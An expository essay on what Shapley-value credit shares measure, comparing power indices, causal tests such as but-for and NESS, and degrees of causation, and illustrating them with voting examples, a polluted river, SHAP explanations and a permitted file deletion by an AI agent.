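# Whether Shapley-style credit shares measure power, causal contribution or responsibility

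## Credit shares, causal models and a worked example

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the parties who produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can gain by acting together. Economists have used it to split costs and profits, political scientists to compare the influence of council members, and computer scientists to divide a machine-learning model's output among its inputs. A party's credit share is its Shapley value as a fraction of the total.

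Suppose that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer for someone, deletes a file at a user's request. The agent would not have obeyed without permission. The developer who built it had left deletion allowed by default, and the operator, the business that offers the agent to its customers, had also allowed it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent reads before any request. Either permission would have been enough. Shapley's rule assigns two-thirds of the deletion to the user and one-sixth each to the developer and the operator. Writers accept the arithmetic but disagree about what the shares measure. Some say power, some say causal contribution and some say responsibility, while critics hold that the shares measure none of these.

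### Games and the Shapley value

The rule needs two inputs, a list of players and a worth function. A player can be a person, a firm or a single factor such as an instruction. The players form a set N with n members, and any subset S of N is a coalition, including the empty set and N itself. The worth function v gives each coalition a number v(S), with v(∅) = 0. In economic uses, v(S) is often the money that the members of S could earn together. For an outcome that either happens or does not, Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, sets v(S) = 1 if the members of S can jointly secure it and v(S) = 0 otherwise. He adds the usual condition that a winning coalition, one with v(S) = 1, still wins if it gains members.

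*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the example of three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Two people could lift the trunk, but all three do. In the corresponding game, the worth function v is 1 for any coalition of two or three walkers and 0 for a lone walker or nobody. Napel describes a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a motion, so v is the same, and any measure that takes only v as input gives the same answer in both cases.

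Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the difference i makes by joining it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The obvious rule for dividing the total, crediting each player with its marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others, can give out too little or too much. In the tree case, each walker gets nothing, because the other two could have managed without that walker. When every player is indispensable, each has a marginal contribution of 1, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides, so the credits add up to n when the total is only 1.

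Shapley's solution was to average over coalitions of every size. Let the players arrive one at a time, note what each adds on arrival, and take the average over all n! possible orders. In symbols, player i's Shapley value is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The factorials count orders: the members of S can arrive before i in |S|! ways, and the remaining players can arrive afterwards in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three players, a contribution to the empty coalition or to the other two together has weight 1/3, and a contribution to one particular other player has weight 1/6. (The Penrose measure, an older index of voting power, weights all these coalitions equally.) In the tree case it is always the second walker to arrive who turns 0 into 1. Each walker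 comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The orders need not correspond to anything that happened. The walkers lifted at the same moment.

The averaging may look arbitrary, and the usual defence of it is axiomatic. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *The Shapley value*, a textbook chapter, present it as the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the worth of the full coalition, Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N).
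- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for all such S, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: a player who never adds anything receives nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, and a third game gives each coalition the sum of its worths in those two, then each player's value in the third game is also the sum. That is, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

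Shapley used three axioms, one of which combined efficiency and the null player condition. Additivity must be adjusted when worths can only be 0 or 1, because adding two such games gives the full coalition a worth of 2. For these games Napel uses a substitute, the transfer property. Given two games v and w, a coalition wins in the game v ∧ w if it wins in both, and in the game v ∨ w if it wins in at least one. The transfer property requires that φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) = φᵢ(v ∧ w) + φᵢ(v ∨ w). Efficiency, the null player condition and equal treatment of players in equal roles are easy to accept for many purposes. Additivity and its substitute are harder to justify, and Braham and van Hees single out additivity as doubtful when the subject is causes.

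Shapley did not have causes in mind when he defined his value. His paper, reprinted as *A value for n-person games* (2009), assumes that players can evaluate every prospect they might face, and he wanted these to include the prospect of having to play a game. He also assumed that utility is transferable between players, that games are cooperative, and that the worth function represents a game adequately. Fourteen years after the paper first appeared, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

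Later writers often describe the Shapley value's purpose as fair division. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of causal reasoning about software, describes the value as originally a way to distribute a financial surplus fairly among its producers. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats it as a normative answer to the question of how much each player should be paid, with more going to those who contribute more to the groups they belong to. What a place in a game is worth before play, what a player ought to be paid, and which acts caused a past event are three different questions, so using the value to measure causes requires a separate argument.

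### Causal models, but-for causes and the NESS test

Computer scientists and philosophers who work on that last question often use causal models. A causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of others. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains the idea with a forest fire. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. Similarly, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. Lightning and matches determine whether there is a fire, but starting a fire some other way would not make lightning strike. Factors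 outside the model determine whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops the match.

In an intervention, the modeller replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value, leaves every other equation unchanged and solves the model again. To find out what would have happened without the arsonist, the modeller sets MD to 0 and checks whether FF is still 1.

Interventions let us state the lawyers' "but-for" test exactly. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) defines an event as a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and setting the event's variable to some other value by intervention would have prevented the outcome. Everything downstream may change as the equations dictate, but the modeller may not alter anything else.

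This test fails in the tree trunk example. If any one walker had not lifted, the other two would still have raised the trunk, so no walker's effort is a but-for cause of the rescue. Braham and van Hees call the resulting verdict, that nobody's action had any causal status, clearly unsatisfactory. The rescue is overdetermined, meaning that more causes were present than the outcome needed. Which cases count as overdetermined depends partly on one's theory of causation. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination relative to a theory, as any case in which something counts as a cause under that theory but fails the but-for test.

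The test fails in a different way in cases of preemption. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it. Only Suzy's rock actually broke the bottle, whereas all three walkers were bearing the weight of the trunk. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which uses causal models to explain automated decisions, treats overdetermination and preemption as the two basic patterns in which changing a single cause does not change the outcome.

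Legal theorists commonly handle overdetermination with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first stated the test, and Richard Wright developed and named it. A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually obtained and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. The walkers form three pairs, each sufficient to lift the trunk but insufficient if one member drops out. Every walker belongs to two of these pairs, so every walker counts as a cause. A child who was picking up twigs near the trunk does not, because any sufficient set that includes the child would still be sufficient without the child.

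Braham and van Hees distinguish a weak version of the test, which is the one just given, from a strong version in which every member of the set must be necessary for the set to be sufficient. In a game like this one, both versions identify the same causes. If removing a condition makes a sufficient set insufficient, one can discard superfluous members one at a time until every remaining member is necessary, and that condition will still be among them. The versions give different results only when one counts how many sets each condition belongs to.

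The weak point of the NESS test is the word "sufficient". Halpern argues this using a variant of one of Wright's examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, but the drinking alone does not, so the test seems to count Claire's act as a cause even though David's shot killed Pamela. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death without that condition, because she either lives until the poison takes effect and dies of it, or is already dead by then.

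The objection is good, but it applies only to preemption and to cases where the mechanism is unclear. When an explicit rule determines which sets are sufficient, and no route to the outcome interrupts another, the NESS test gives definite and sensible answers. The tree trunk is such a case, and so is the deleted file, provided the details are right.

### The deleted file

Let U be 1 if the user asks for the deletion, D be 1 if the developer's default permits it, and O be 1 if the operator's system prompt permits it. Let F be 1 if the agent deletes the file. The model has one equation for the outcome:

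F = min(U, max(D, O)).

All three conditions hold, so F = 1. A player's baseline is what takes its place when it counts as absent. In this example, the user's baseline is making no request, and the developer's and the operator's is giving no permission. The example also assumes that the agent reads both permissions before it acts. If it stopped at the first permission it found, the other would be in Billy's position, and the case would be one of preemption.

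The corresponding game has the players U, D and O. The coalitions {U, D}, {U, O} and {U, D, O} have worth 1, and the rest have worth 0. The players could join in six different orders.

| Order of joining | Worth after each arrival | Player who changes 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| U, D, O | 0, 1, 1 | D |
| U, O, D | 0, 1, 1 | O |
| D, U, O | 0, 1, 1 | U |
| D, O, U | 0, 0, 1 | U |
| O, U, D | 0, 1, 1 | U |
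| O, D, U | 0, 0, 1 | U |

The user's request makes the difference in four of the six orders and each permission in one, which gives Shapley values of 2/3 for U and 1/6 each for D and O. These values add up to 1, so they are also the credit shares.

The axioms give the same numbers without considering orders. Suppose only the developer can give permission, so a coalition wins if it contains both the user and the developer. The operator is a null player and receives 0, while the user and developer are interchangeable and receive 1/2 each. Similarly, if only the operator can give permission, the user and operator receive 1/2 each and the developer receives 0. A coalition can delete the file if it wins at least one of these two games. In a third game, where a coalition must win both, all three players are needed and each receives 1/3 by symmetry. The transfer property then gives the user 1/2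 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the developer and operator 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. The result depends on the transfer property because the other axioms settle only the three simpler games.

The causal model gives a different pattern, in which only the user's request is a but-for cause. Setting U to 0 by intervention gives F = min(0, 1) = 0, so the file is not deleted. Setting D to 0 gives F = min(1, max(0, 1)) = 1, because the operator's permission is still in place, and setting O to 0 also leaves F at 1. The two permissions, the default and the system prompt, do pass the NESS test, because either one together with the request suffices for the deletion, while the request alone does not.

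Later theories mostly agree that the user is a cause. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the definition he and Judea Pearl developed, which extend the but-for test to harder cases. Theories differ over the two permissions and over whether causes come in degrees. One proposal for grading them, the degree of responsibility, is based on how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the event.

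The but-for test and the Shapley value are more closely related than they look. In this example, the but-for test gives a player's marginal contribution to the other two combined, which is 1 for U and 0 for D and O. The Shapley value gives that contribution a weight of 1/3 and averages in contributions to smaller coalitions. The developer's share of 1/6 comes entirely from the order U, D, O, in which the default joins a request that the operator has not permitted. That situation did not arise, because the operator's permission was there all along. The user's share is less than 1 because in two of the orders the request comes first, before any permission is in place. Such hypothetical situations are what matters if the shares measure what the parties could do, but anyone who reads the shares as a record of what happened has to explain why these situations should count.

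Both calculations also depend on how the modeller divides the case into variables. Halpern and Pearl hold in *Causes and Explanations* that a causal claim is true only relative to a model, and they count this as an advantage of their approach. If the modeller merged the two permissions into a single variable, that variable would be a but-for cause of the deletion, and the user's share in the corresponding two-player game would drop from 2/3 to 1/2.

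### What a share might measure

A party's power is what it could bring about, given the ways the others might act. Its causal contribution is what its act did bring about in a particular case. Its responsibility is what it can be held answerable for, which may depend on what it knew, what authority it had and how free it was to act otherwise. Baier and colleagues make a related distinction between forward-looking notions, which concern what might happen, and backward-looking ones, which start from an effect that has already occurred. Under this distinction, power is forward-looking and causal contribution is backward-looking.

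A single voter's power, causal contribution and responsibility can differ. Braham and van Hees describe a committee of five whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, where a proposal needs 51 to pass. The first three members vote for a proposal that will foreseeably harm someone outside the committee, and the other two vote against. The third member has some power under these rules. Napel, whose example has the same weights and threshold, gives each 15-vote member a Shapley value of 7/60. Yet the third member's vote made no causal contribution. The first two members had 55 votes between them, and neither could have reached 51 with only the third, so any set of the votes cast that was sufficient to pass the proposal would have been sufficient without the third member's. Braham and van Hees add that one could still hold the third member blameworthy, since the harm was foreseeable and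 the vote made no contribution only because of how the others happened to vote.

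## The view that credit shares measure power

The committee member whose vote made no contribution still had a Shapley value of 7/60. This is consistent with the view that credit shares measure power, because the 7/60 reflects what the voting rules allowed the member to do, and the vote did not change those rules.

Shapley and Shubik put this view forward in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), a year after Shapley published his value. They wanted to work out in advance how a legislature's rules divide power among its members. The designers of a new system can usually foresee its effects only roughly, and may build in a bias they neither intended nor suspected. Shapley and Shubik proposed measuring each member's power by that member's Shapley value in the voting game, now called the Shapley-Shubik index. The random order in which players join becomes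 the order in which members support a motion.

Shapley and Shubik also argued that any other measure would conflict with either symmetry or additivity. By additivity they meant that two strictly independent parts of a committee system can be assessed separately. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject, reply that this claim is false. The proof that Shapley and Shubik relied on needs additivity in its original form, which does not work for voting games. Pradeep Dubey repaired the proof in 1975 using the transfer property, but Felsenthal and Machover do not find that property compelling as a condition on voting power. So the axioms alone do not establish that the index measures power.

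### Luxembourg's vote

The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, is the standard example of how a member's share of the votes can differ from its power. From 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one. A motion needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could make a difference only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Luxembourg was therefore a null player, with an index of 0, although it had half as many votes as Belgium. Belgium had about 12 per cent of the votes and an index of 0.15, while each of the three large members had an index of 0.233, close to its share of the votes.

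Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, qualifies the textbook story. The 12-vote rule applied on its own only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other decisions by weighted voting also needed the approval of four of the six members. If only the three large members voted in favour, they had enough votes but were one country short, and Luxembourg could be the fourth. That one combination gave it an index of 1/60. The extra condition gave Luxembourg some power without changing its weight, which is the kind of effect Shapley and Shubik wanted to detect.

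### Two ways to be uncertain about the others

The index can also be read as a probability, with no queue of voters. Call a player decisive if, given what the others do, its own choice settles whether the outcome happens. Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley-Shubik index is a player's chance of being decisive when all players share one acceptance rate. Each of them accepts with probability p, and p itself is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Take a coalition S of s players that does not include player i. For a given p, the chance that the members of S accept and the remaining n − s − 1 players refuse is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Averaging over all values of p gives

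∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ dp = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!,

which is the weight that Shapley's formula gives to S.

The Penrose measure is a player's chance of being decisive when every other player flips a fair coin, which makes all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the others equally likely. Lionel Penrose, a psychiatrist and geneticist, proposed it in 1946, eight years before Shapley and Shubik's paper. Political scientists overlooked his work, and several people reinvented the measure, including the lawyer John Banzhaf, after whom it is often named.

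Penrose began with success rather than decisiveness, reasoning that a powerful voter should end up on the winning side more often than a weak one. Since a voter with no power is still on the winning side half the time by luck, he took the excess over one half and, in his later version, doubled it. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2003) applies this measure to the 1958 Council. The six members could vote in 64 ways, and France was on the winning side in 42 of them. Its power was therefore 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 5/16, which is also its chance of being decisive. Belgium's power was 3/16, and Luxembourg's was 0 because it was on the winning side exactly half the time.

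In the file-deletion example, "accepting" means making the request or giving permission. The user is decisive unless both permissions are missing. With a shared rate p, the user's chance of being decisive is 1 − (1 − p)², which averages to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The developer is decisive if the user asks and the operator gives no permission. The probability of this is p(1 − p), which averages to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The operator's chance is the same. With fair coins, the user's chance is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and the developer and operator each have 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. These add up to 5/4 because two players can be decisive at once. For example, if the user asks and only the developer permits deletion, either of them could prevent it.

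The two measures differ because a shared rate makes players more likely to choose alike. Any two players make the same choice two-thirds of the time instead of half. If each player's unknown rate were drawn separately, the result would be the Penrose measure again, because each player would accept half the time, independently of the rest. A shared rate would suit a case in which the user, the developer and the operator all respond to the same thing, such as how risky deletions seem, while independent coin flips would suit parties who decide for unrelated reasons.

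### Influence or a share of a prize

The sociologist James Coleman criticized the Shapley-Shubik index in 1971. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, divides the criticism into two parts. Coleman objected to the use of orderings, which gives different weights to coalitions of different sizes, and to treating a vote as a contest in which rivals bargain over a fixed payoff. A legislature normally decides whether to take an action, such as banning the pollution of a river, that has consequences for everyone which the winners cannot divide among themselves. Coleman allowed some exceptions, such as a party convention where delegations that back the winning candidate can expect jobs.

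He proposed separate measures of the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. Both assume that each player decides by a coin flip. The first is a player's chance of being decisive given that the action goes ahead, and the second is the same chance given that it does not. In the file-deletion game, three of the eight coalitions produce a deletion. The user could have stopped it in all three and the developer in one, so their powers to prevent are 1 and 1/3. In the five coalitions that produce no deletion, the user could have brought one about in three and the developer in one, so their powers to initiate are 3/5 and 1/5. The Penrose measure is the harmonic mean of the two powers, so it does not show that the user has a complete veto but not complete control.

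In 1998, Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker turned Coleman's objection into a distinction between two kinds of power. I-power is a voter's influence over whether a motion passes. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winning side. On their account, the Penrose measure quantifies I-power and the Shapley-Shubik index quantifies P-power.

Part of their reason is that the index is a special case of the Shapley value, which game theorists commonly interpret as a player's expected payoff. Shapley himself wrote of voting games that "the acquisition of power is the payoff". The other part is how the index behaves. Machover's *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* compares two committees of seven, one that needs unanimity and one that decides by simple majority. Every member of either committee has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/7. This makes sense as an expected share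 of a prize, since the seven members are in identical positions, but giving both committees the same figure looks wrong for influence. If the others flip coins, a member of the first committee is decisive only when all six vote yes, which has probability 1/64. A member of the second is decisive when the other six split three-three, which has probability 20/64.

P-power also presupposes binding agreements about how to divide the prize. The partners must be able to check how each of them voted, so the notion makes no sense for a secret ballot. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that the index succeeds even as a measure of P-power, because nobody has a convincing general theory of how three or more players would bargain.

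Some defenders of the index have relied on the random queue. Manfred Holler and Mika Widgrén argued that the orderings represent voters' preferences in randomised form. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) reply by citing Shapley and Shubik's own warning that arranging people in every possible order is "just a convenient conceptual device".

Straffin's result is a better defence. It involves no prize or bargaining and applies to secret ballots, so it makes the index a measure of influence. It also explains the two committees of seven. With a shared acceptance rate, unanimous support is much more common than with coin flips, and a member's chance of being decisive is 1/7 under either rule. Machover accepts that this justifies the index as a measure of I-power, but he replies that the measure no longer depends on the voting rule alone, because it assumes that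 voters behave like clones. He and Felsenthal hold that we should assume coin flips when we know only the rule, since they treat every way of voting as equally likely.

The distinction between I-power and P-power is real, but this last reply is weaker than it looks. Assuming a shared unknown rate is also a way to represent ignorance. It makes every number of acceptances, from none to all, equally likely, and all coalitions of the same size equally likely. Coin flips imply that among 100 voters the number voting yes will be between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time, which is a confident prediction about people we supposedly know nothing about. But a voting rule also gives no reason to assume that voters' choices are correlated, so neither assumption is neutral. The user's two-thirds can count as a measure of influence over the deletion only for someone who accepts the shared-rate assumption,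 which the number alone does not reveal.

Leech remarks that nobody ever seems to have properly answered Coleman's arguments, but researchers still use the Shapley-Shubik index. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) looks for changes to the current majority rule that would make decisions easier without redistributing power. It finds that the proportion of winning coalitions could rise from 13.2 to 20.8 per cent while every member's index changed by less than 3.5 per cent.

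### Players who influence one another

Neither probability reading allows one player's choice to affect another's. A shared rate makes choices correlated, but no player in that model persuades or copies another. Calculating a player's chance of being decisive from realistic probabilities does not fix this. Bovens and Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, discuss an example of Machover's that shows why. Suppose a committee of five decides by simple majority, and at least four members always vote the same way. No single vote is ever decisive, so every member scores zero, yet it would be absurd to conclude that none of them has any influence.

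Bovens and Beisbart use a causal network, which is a causal model with probabilities attached. For the cases in which a voter votes no, they calculate how much more likely the motion would have been to pass if an intervention had changed that vote to yes. The change carries through to anyone who follows this voter's lead, but whatever the vote does not affect keeps the probabilities it had conditional on the original no. They then do the same for a change from yes to no and average the two differences, weighted by how often the voter votes each way.

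Their main example is a court that decides by majority, with three judges named after members of the US Supreme Court. Scalia and Ginsburg each make up their own minds and vote yes half the time. Thomas watches Scalia and votes the same way with probability 0.9. When Scalia votes no, a proposal passes only if Thomas and Ginsburg both vote yes, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If Scalia had voted yes instead, Thomas would probably have followed, and the proposal would have failed only if Thomas and Ginsburg both voted no, so it would have passed with probability 0.95. Changing Scalia's vote from no to yes therefore raises the probability of passing by 0.9. By symmetry, changing it from yes to no lowers the probability by the same amount, so Scalia's influence is 0.9.

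Thomas's influence is lower, at 0.5, because Scalia does not follow Thomas. When Thomas votes no, Scalia has voted no with probability 0.9, and changing Thomas's vote does not change that probability. The change therefore raises the chance of passing only from 0.05 to 0.55. Ginsburg's influence is 0.1 because the other two usually vote together.

If Scalia and Thomas agreed just as often because they shared an ideology, and not because one followed the other, the voting records would look the same. On Bovens and Beisbart's measure, Scalia's influence would drop to 0.5, while the other two would keep theirs. Scalia's plain chance of being decisive is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish leading a colleague from merely agreeing with one.

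The measure reduces to the Penrose measure when all votes are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. A voter's choice then gives no information about the other votes and has no effect on them, so changing it changes the outcome only when it is decisive. A later version, in *How to make a difference* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2009), is the probability that the outcome would have been different if the voter had voted differently. It also gives the opinion leader 0.9. For any voter who influences no other voter, it equals the chance of being decisive, even if their votes are correlated. It reduces to the Penrose measure under the same conditions as the earlier version.

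We can apply either version to the deleted file. Suppose the operator always copies the developer's default into the system prompt, and the user and the developer decide by independent coin flips. The developer now controls both permissions, so its influence doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. The user's influence falls from 3/4 to 1/2 because there is no longer a second independent chance of permission. The operator's stays at 1/4 because it could still grant a permission the developer had withheld. The Shapley values don't change, because the rule that turns requests and permissions into deletions is the same.

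Bovens and Beisbart consider the objection that voting theorists want to know how much influence the decision rule gives a voter, apart from any influence over other voters. They answer that the two cannot be separated in the real world. This goes too far, since assuming that votes are independent coin flips isolates the rule's part, and someone designing a constitution may want to measure only that part. Their measure is better for measuring a voter's influence in practice, but it requires causal knowledge that voting records may not supply. To tell whether Scalia leads Thomas or merely agrees with him, an investigator would have to find out who votes first, or change one judge's vote and see whether the other follows.

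### Power and past outcomes

Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful. The four largest members of the European Union had equal weights in its Council under the 1995 rules, though their diplomatic skill and political weight surely differed. Felsenthal and Machover think a measure based on the rule alone is mainly useful for designing and assessing rules. Coleman similarly warns in the abstract of *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) that analysing the power given by the rules is not itself a basis for predicting behaviour, though it can contribute to one.

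Beisbart and Bovens come closer to actual events, because they also define a voter's power on a single occasion. Suppose A, B and C all vote no under majority rule, and B always copies A. If A had voted yes, B would have too, and the motion would have passed, so A had a power of 1. B and C had a power of zero, since neither could have changed the result alone. When the votes are known and the causal links are certain, this measure is the but-for test applied to votes, and it has the same problem with overdetermination. If B had voted no independently, all three voters would have had a power of zero, like the three walkers who lifted the tree trunk.

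Defenders of the power reading can accept all this, because power is a property of a rule, or of a rule together with a pattern of influence, and exists whether or not anyone uses it. But they have to concede that a measure of power does not identify who caused a given outcome. Felsenthal and Machover (2008) themselves proposed a separate measure for a voter's causal contribution to a single past decision. Suppose that Germany, France and Italy had passed a motion in the 1958 Council with their 12 votes while the other three members voted against it. Belgium, one of those three, would still have had a Shapley-Shubik index of 0.15, although it had done nothing to bring about the motion's passage.

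## The view that credit shares measure causal contribution

Belgium's voting power of 0.15 comes from coalitions that Belgium might have joined. To measure what a member actually did, one can apply the same calculation with the acts people performed as the players. A set of acts wins if it was enough for the outcome. For the motion that Germany, France and Italy passed, each of their votes gets a third of the credit, and Belgium's vote against gets none.

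Braham and van Hees developed this idea into a theory of degrees of causation. People readily say that someone failed an exam more because of idleness than because of hard questions, and anyone who divides liability in proportion to causal contribution has to put a number on such claims. One objection is that an event either is a cause of an outcome or is not, which Braham and van Hees compare to being pregnant. Hart and Honoré accepted talk of "main" and "principal" causes but thought it unavoidably vague. Braham and van Hees reply that these phrases show how people speak but leave open what would make one cause the main one.

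### Counting an act's contributions

Their answer starts from the NESS test. An act makes what they call a specific contribution whenever it is necessary for some set of performed acts to be sufficient for the outcome, and specific contributions have no degrees. In the committee whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed, if only the first two vote yes, the vote worth 35 is no more of a cause than the vote worth 20, because the motion needed both to pass. But a single act can make several specific contributions, each to a different set, and we can count them.

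In the deleted file, the sufficient sets are {U, D}, {U, O} and {U, D, O}. The user's request is necessary to all three. The developer's default is necessary only to {U, D}, because in the full set the operator's permission would make up for its absence. The operator's permission is likewise necessary only to {U, O}. The counts are therefore 3, 1 and 1, and dividing by their total gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. In general, act i's share is

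βᵢ = |Cᵢ| / Σⱼ |Cⱼ|,

where Cᵢ contains every set of performed acts that is sufficient for the outcome and would not be sufficient without i. This is the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index, which is the Penrose measure scaled so that the figures add up to 1, a step to which Felsenthal and Machover object.

The count uses the weak NESS test. Lawyers and philosophers usually prefer the strong one, which admits only sets whose members are all necessary, but Braham and van Hees show that it gives strange shares. Suppose a committee of five adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote for it. Under the strong test, member 1's vote belongs to one set, the one containing it alone, while every other vote belongs to three. Member 1 would get 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, although member 1 could have passed the proposal alone. The weak test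 also counts the sets in which member 1's vote is joined by one or two votes that would not have been enough without it. This brings member 1's total to 11 sets, so member 1 gets 11/23 and the others 3/23 each.

### The polluted river

Braham and van Hees apply the count to firms that poison a river. In one version, firm 1 dumps toxins T1 and T3, and firm 2 dumps T2. T1 alone would kill all the fish, and so would T2 and T3 together. T1 is necessary for the sufficiency of three sets ({T1}, {T1, T2} and {T1, T3}), while T2 and T3 are each necessary for that of only one, {T2, T3}. The counts total five, so T1 has a share of 3/5, and T2 and T3 have 1/5 each. A firm's share is the sum of the shares of its acts, which gives firm 1 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 and firm 2 1/5.

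Firm 2 contributed to the death of the fish, although it had no power to kill them alone or to save them by holding back. Braham and van Hees defend this conclusion by imagining a similar case in which firm 1 dumped only T3. In that case, the fish would have died because firm 2 dumped T2.

The players here are acts of dumping because treating each firm as one player gives odd results. For example, a firm that took over a rival's dumping would get a smaller share than the two firms had together, although the river received the same toxins. When firms dump different amounts of the same toxin, Braham and van Hees divide the amounts into equal portions. If firm 1 dumps two litres, firm 2 dumps half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill the fish, there are five half-litre portions, and any two are enough to kill the fish. Each portion gets 1/5, so the firms get 4/5 and 1/5, in proportion to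 what they dumped.

This case for degrees of causation does not support Shapley's weights. Both measures add up the same specific contributions, but the Shapley value counts the user's contribution to the full set twice as heavily as the contribution to each of the two pairs, so it gives the user 2/3 instead of 3/5. Braham and van Hees considered an index of causation based on the Shapley value and rejected it because of additivity. Combining two games produces a new causal structure, and they see no reason why the causal shares in it should follow from the shares in the original two. They use the same argument to defend their own index's violation of the transfer property.

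This is a good argument against Shapley's weights, but equal weights need a defence too. Braham and van Hees call their count empirical because the acts in it occurred and people could observe them. However, the walkers lifted the tree trunk only once. Any two of them could have lifted it without the third, but that is a fact about what would have happened, and the three possible pairs do not amount to three rescues. The count gives a sensible ranking, because an act that is necessary to more sets is harder to replace. It is less clear that the user contributed exactly three times as much to the deletion as the developer did.

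### Dividing a coin toss

None of the acts in these examples causes another, but the inputs of a machine-learning model often affect one another. Most of the recent work on causal versions of the Shapley value comes from attempts to explain such models. A model computes a prediction, such as a loan applicant's risk of default, from inputs called features. SHAP, the most widely used method of explaining predictions, takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and uses Shapley values to divide it among the features. The worth of a set of features is the average prediction when those features have their actual values and the others are treated as unknown, minus the overall average prediction.

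This works well in a simple case. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the features are independent and the model is a weighted sum, each feature gets its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. This is harder when features depend on one another, because there are then several ways to treat a feature as unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the worth function as often the most consequential modelling choice.

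Let X be the toss of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1. Let Y copy X, and let the model take only Y as input and output its value. Suppose X and Y are both 1, so the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, so there is a gain of 1/2 to divide between X and Y.

An analyst who varies the inputs separately fixes X at 1 and draws Y as if it were independent of X. The average output stays at 1/2, so X adds nothing. Fixing Y at 1 raises the output to 1, so Y gets the whole gain whichever input is fixed first.

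An analyst who intervenes in the causal model gets a different worth function. Setting X to 1 also makes Y equal 1, so X alone produces the whole gain of 1/2. Setting Y to 1 does too. Whichever variable joins first therefore gets 1/2 and the other gets nothing, and averaging over the two orders gives each variable 1/4.

The analyst can also require causes to join before their effects. Only the order X, Y remains, so X gets everything.

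| Treatment of the inputs | Worth of {X} | Worth of {Y} | Worth of {X, Y} | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied separately | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Interventions in the causal model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causes join first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The zero for X correctly measures the effect of editing the X entry in the model's input while leaving Y alone, and the 1/2 for X measures the effect of turning the coin over. The even split is harder to interpret because no single intervention changes the output by 1/4.

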